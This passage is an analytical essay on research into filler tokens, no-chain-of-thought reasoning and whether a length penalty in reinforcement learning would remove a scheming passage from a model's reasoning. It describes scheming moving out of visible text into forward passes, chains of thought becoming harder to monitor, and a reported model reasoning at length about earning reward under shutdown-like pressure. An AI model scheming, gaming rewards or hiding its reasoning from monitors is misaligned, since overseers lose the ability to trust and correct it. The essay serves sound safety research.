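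By late 2025, some models could solve more problems when the prompt included extra tokens that added no information. Ryan Greenblatt's *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* tested models on 907 mostly easy competition problems and made them answer immediately, without written reasoning. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45% of the problems with no filler and 51% when the numbers from 1 to 300 followed the problem. Rows of dots raised the score to 50%, and placeholder Latin raised it to 51%. Stating the problem five times instead of once also gave 51%.

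The gains were larger on randomly generated arithmetic with six to eight numbers, where stating the problem ten times raised Opus 4.5's score from 46% to 60%. Greenblatt's results do not establish whether filler helps with anything other than arithmetic, since arithmetic may also be what limits models on the competition problems. Repetition may also help because every word of the second copy can draw on the whole first copy.

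Opus 4.5 did just as well when the prompt described the numbers as distractors, which is evidence against the explanation that the extra text helps only by prompting the model to try harder.

GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 showed no clear gain from repetition or filler. On the arithmetic problems, Gemini 3 Pro rose from 53% to 68% with repetition but fell to 32% with filler. Opus 4.5 scored lower with a count to 1,000 as filler than with a count to 100. A model therefore has to learn to use extra passes, and a longer text does not guarantee more useful work.

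Greenblatt also expressed these results as a time horizon, which is how long a person would need for problems that the model solves half the time. Opus 4.5 estimated the human times for a typical student who had qualified for AIME. With each problem stated five times, Opus 4.5 solved about half of those it rated at three to four minutes. In models that could use repetition at all, repeating the problem lengthened the horizon by a factor of about 1.3. Greenblatt treated the measure more fully in a follow-up, *Measuring no CoT math time horizon (single forward pass)*. These results matter for claims about speed because they show that a model can write no reasoning and still solve problems that take a good student several minutes.

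This ability depends on pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Success at this stage is often measured by perplexity. A perplexity of 8 means the model is as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among eight equally likely ones. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models with lower perplexity after pretraining reason better without a chain of thought, and that some changes to the architecture also help. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) provides further evidence that improvements in perplexity consistently come with improvements in this ability.

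As pretraining improves, a length penalty can shorten the text more than it shortens the computation. A weaker model might have to write out an intermediate sum, while a stronger one could compute it within a pass and skip the line. Token counts and accuracy, the main results in studies of length penalties, would look the same if the model had instead stopped doing unnecessary work. One way to check is to make the model answer immediately, both before and after training with the penalty. If it solves more problems this way after training, some of the work has probably moved from the text into the forward pass.

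### Whether a length penalty would remove scheming

A schemer that writes out its reasoning takes longer to run. If it uses 100 tokens of a 10,000-token chain of thought to decide to play along with its trainers, it needs about 1% more forward passes than a model that leaves those tokens out. That is ten times the 0.1% in Carlsmith's example, and here the hardware actually does extra work.

*Thinking about reasoning models made me less worried about scheming*, a 2025 essay, nevertheless guesses that speed costs do not matter for models like DeepSeek-R1-Zero. DeepSeek trained this model to reason through reinforcement learning, without any pressure to make the written reasoning look harmless. The essay proposes an experiment that starts with a model that schemes, for instance in a short passage at the beginning of its chain of thought, and gives it about as much reinforcement learning as R1-Zero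 had, with a mild length penalty. The essay predicts with a probability of 0.75 that this would not train the scheming away. That probability allows for the experiment failing for incidental reasons, and the author is often more confident in the general claims behind such predictions.

The essay's two reasons are that training leaves room for small inefficiencies and that GRPO explores poorly. GRPO can only compare answers that the model writes, so if every answer to a problem opens with the scheming passage, the penalty cannot favour an answer without it.

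Exploration looks like the stronger reason. Suppose the passage takes 100 tokens, and the lengths of correct answers to a problem have a standard deviation of 2,000. Dropping the passage then shortens an answer by 0.05 standard deviations. If the model writes *n* answers with the passage and *n* without, chance shifts the difference between their average lengths by about √(2/n) standard deviations, which falls to 0.05 when *n* is 800. According to the essay, R1's reinforcement learning took around 10,000 steps. With only 16 answers per step, a model that dropped the passage 1% of the time would produce 1,600 answers without it.

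So a 1% difference is not obviously too small to affect training, provided the model sometimes leaves the passage out. However, the calculation tends to overstate the penalty's influence, because it assumes that the passage has no effect on accuracy and that all the answers being compared are correct. When some are wrong, a mild penalty has very little influence under GRPO.

The penalty could also shorten the passage without removing the scheming. Answers with a slightly briefer version would score slightly better, so training would gradually shrink the passage to a phrase or move the decision into a forward pass. Deciding to perform well may take only a few steps. The essay suggests that powerful scheming probably needs more serial steps than one forward pass of current models provides, which would limit how much of it could move out of the text. But that limit rises as models get better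 at reasoning without writing.

The essay's main reasons for less concern about scheming do not involve speed. Most of what a reasoning model knows comes from pretraining on human text, in which people working hard on a mathematics problem are rarely plotting against the person who set it. Reinforcement learning adds comparatively little information, mostly about how to solve problems better. The essay also argues that the same weights produce both short and long reasoning. A short answer leaves little room for scheming, and good behaviour there should carry over to longer reasoning unless training pushes strongly against it. Speed therefore has an indirect role, because a constraint on short answers might shape what the model does when it has more time. The author's estimate of the probability of scheming in the first AI systems able to speed up alignment research tenfold fell from about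 25% to about 15%.

A commenter disputed the essay's claim that models' written reasoning shows little scheming, citing a version of an OpenAI model from late in its reinforcement learning. In many different environments, this model reasoned explicitly and at great length about what would earn reward, and its reasoning became harder to read as training went on. The commenter thought that R1 doesn't scheme because it has no hidden long-term goals, not because training discourages such reasoning.

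The essay's author replied that many of these environments had prompts that pointed towards rule-breaking, and narrowed the claim to ordinary training environments. The commenter answered that other examples came from separate tests, including one in which the model had no assigned goal. In that test, though, the model read that doing too well would block its deployment and lead to unlearning, so it was still under some pressure to misbehave.

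The example counts against the idea that reinforcement learning generally removes reasoning that is not about the task, since this model did more such reasoning as training continued. It does not test the prediction about length penalties, because reasoning about reward differs from scheming for a hidden goal, and the commenter did not describe a length penalty.

In the proposed experiment, a model trained under a length penalty might stop writing the scheming passage but go on scheming with less visible reasoning. *Monitoring Monitorability* found that longer chains of thought are typically easier to monitor, and *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) lists compression of the chain of thought among the ways its test models had become less monitorable. To check, researchers could give the model a convincing opportunity after training to act on its original goal and see whether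 it does. They could also repeat the experiment with filler in the prompt, which would show whether the model schemes more when it has extra passes that the penalty doesn't count.
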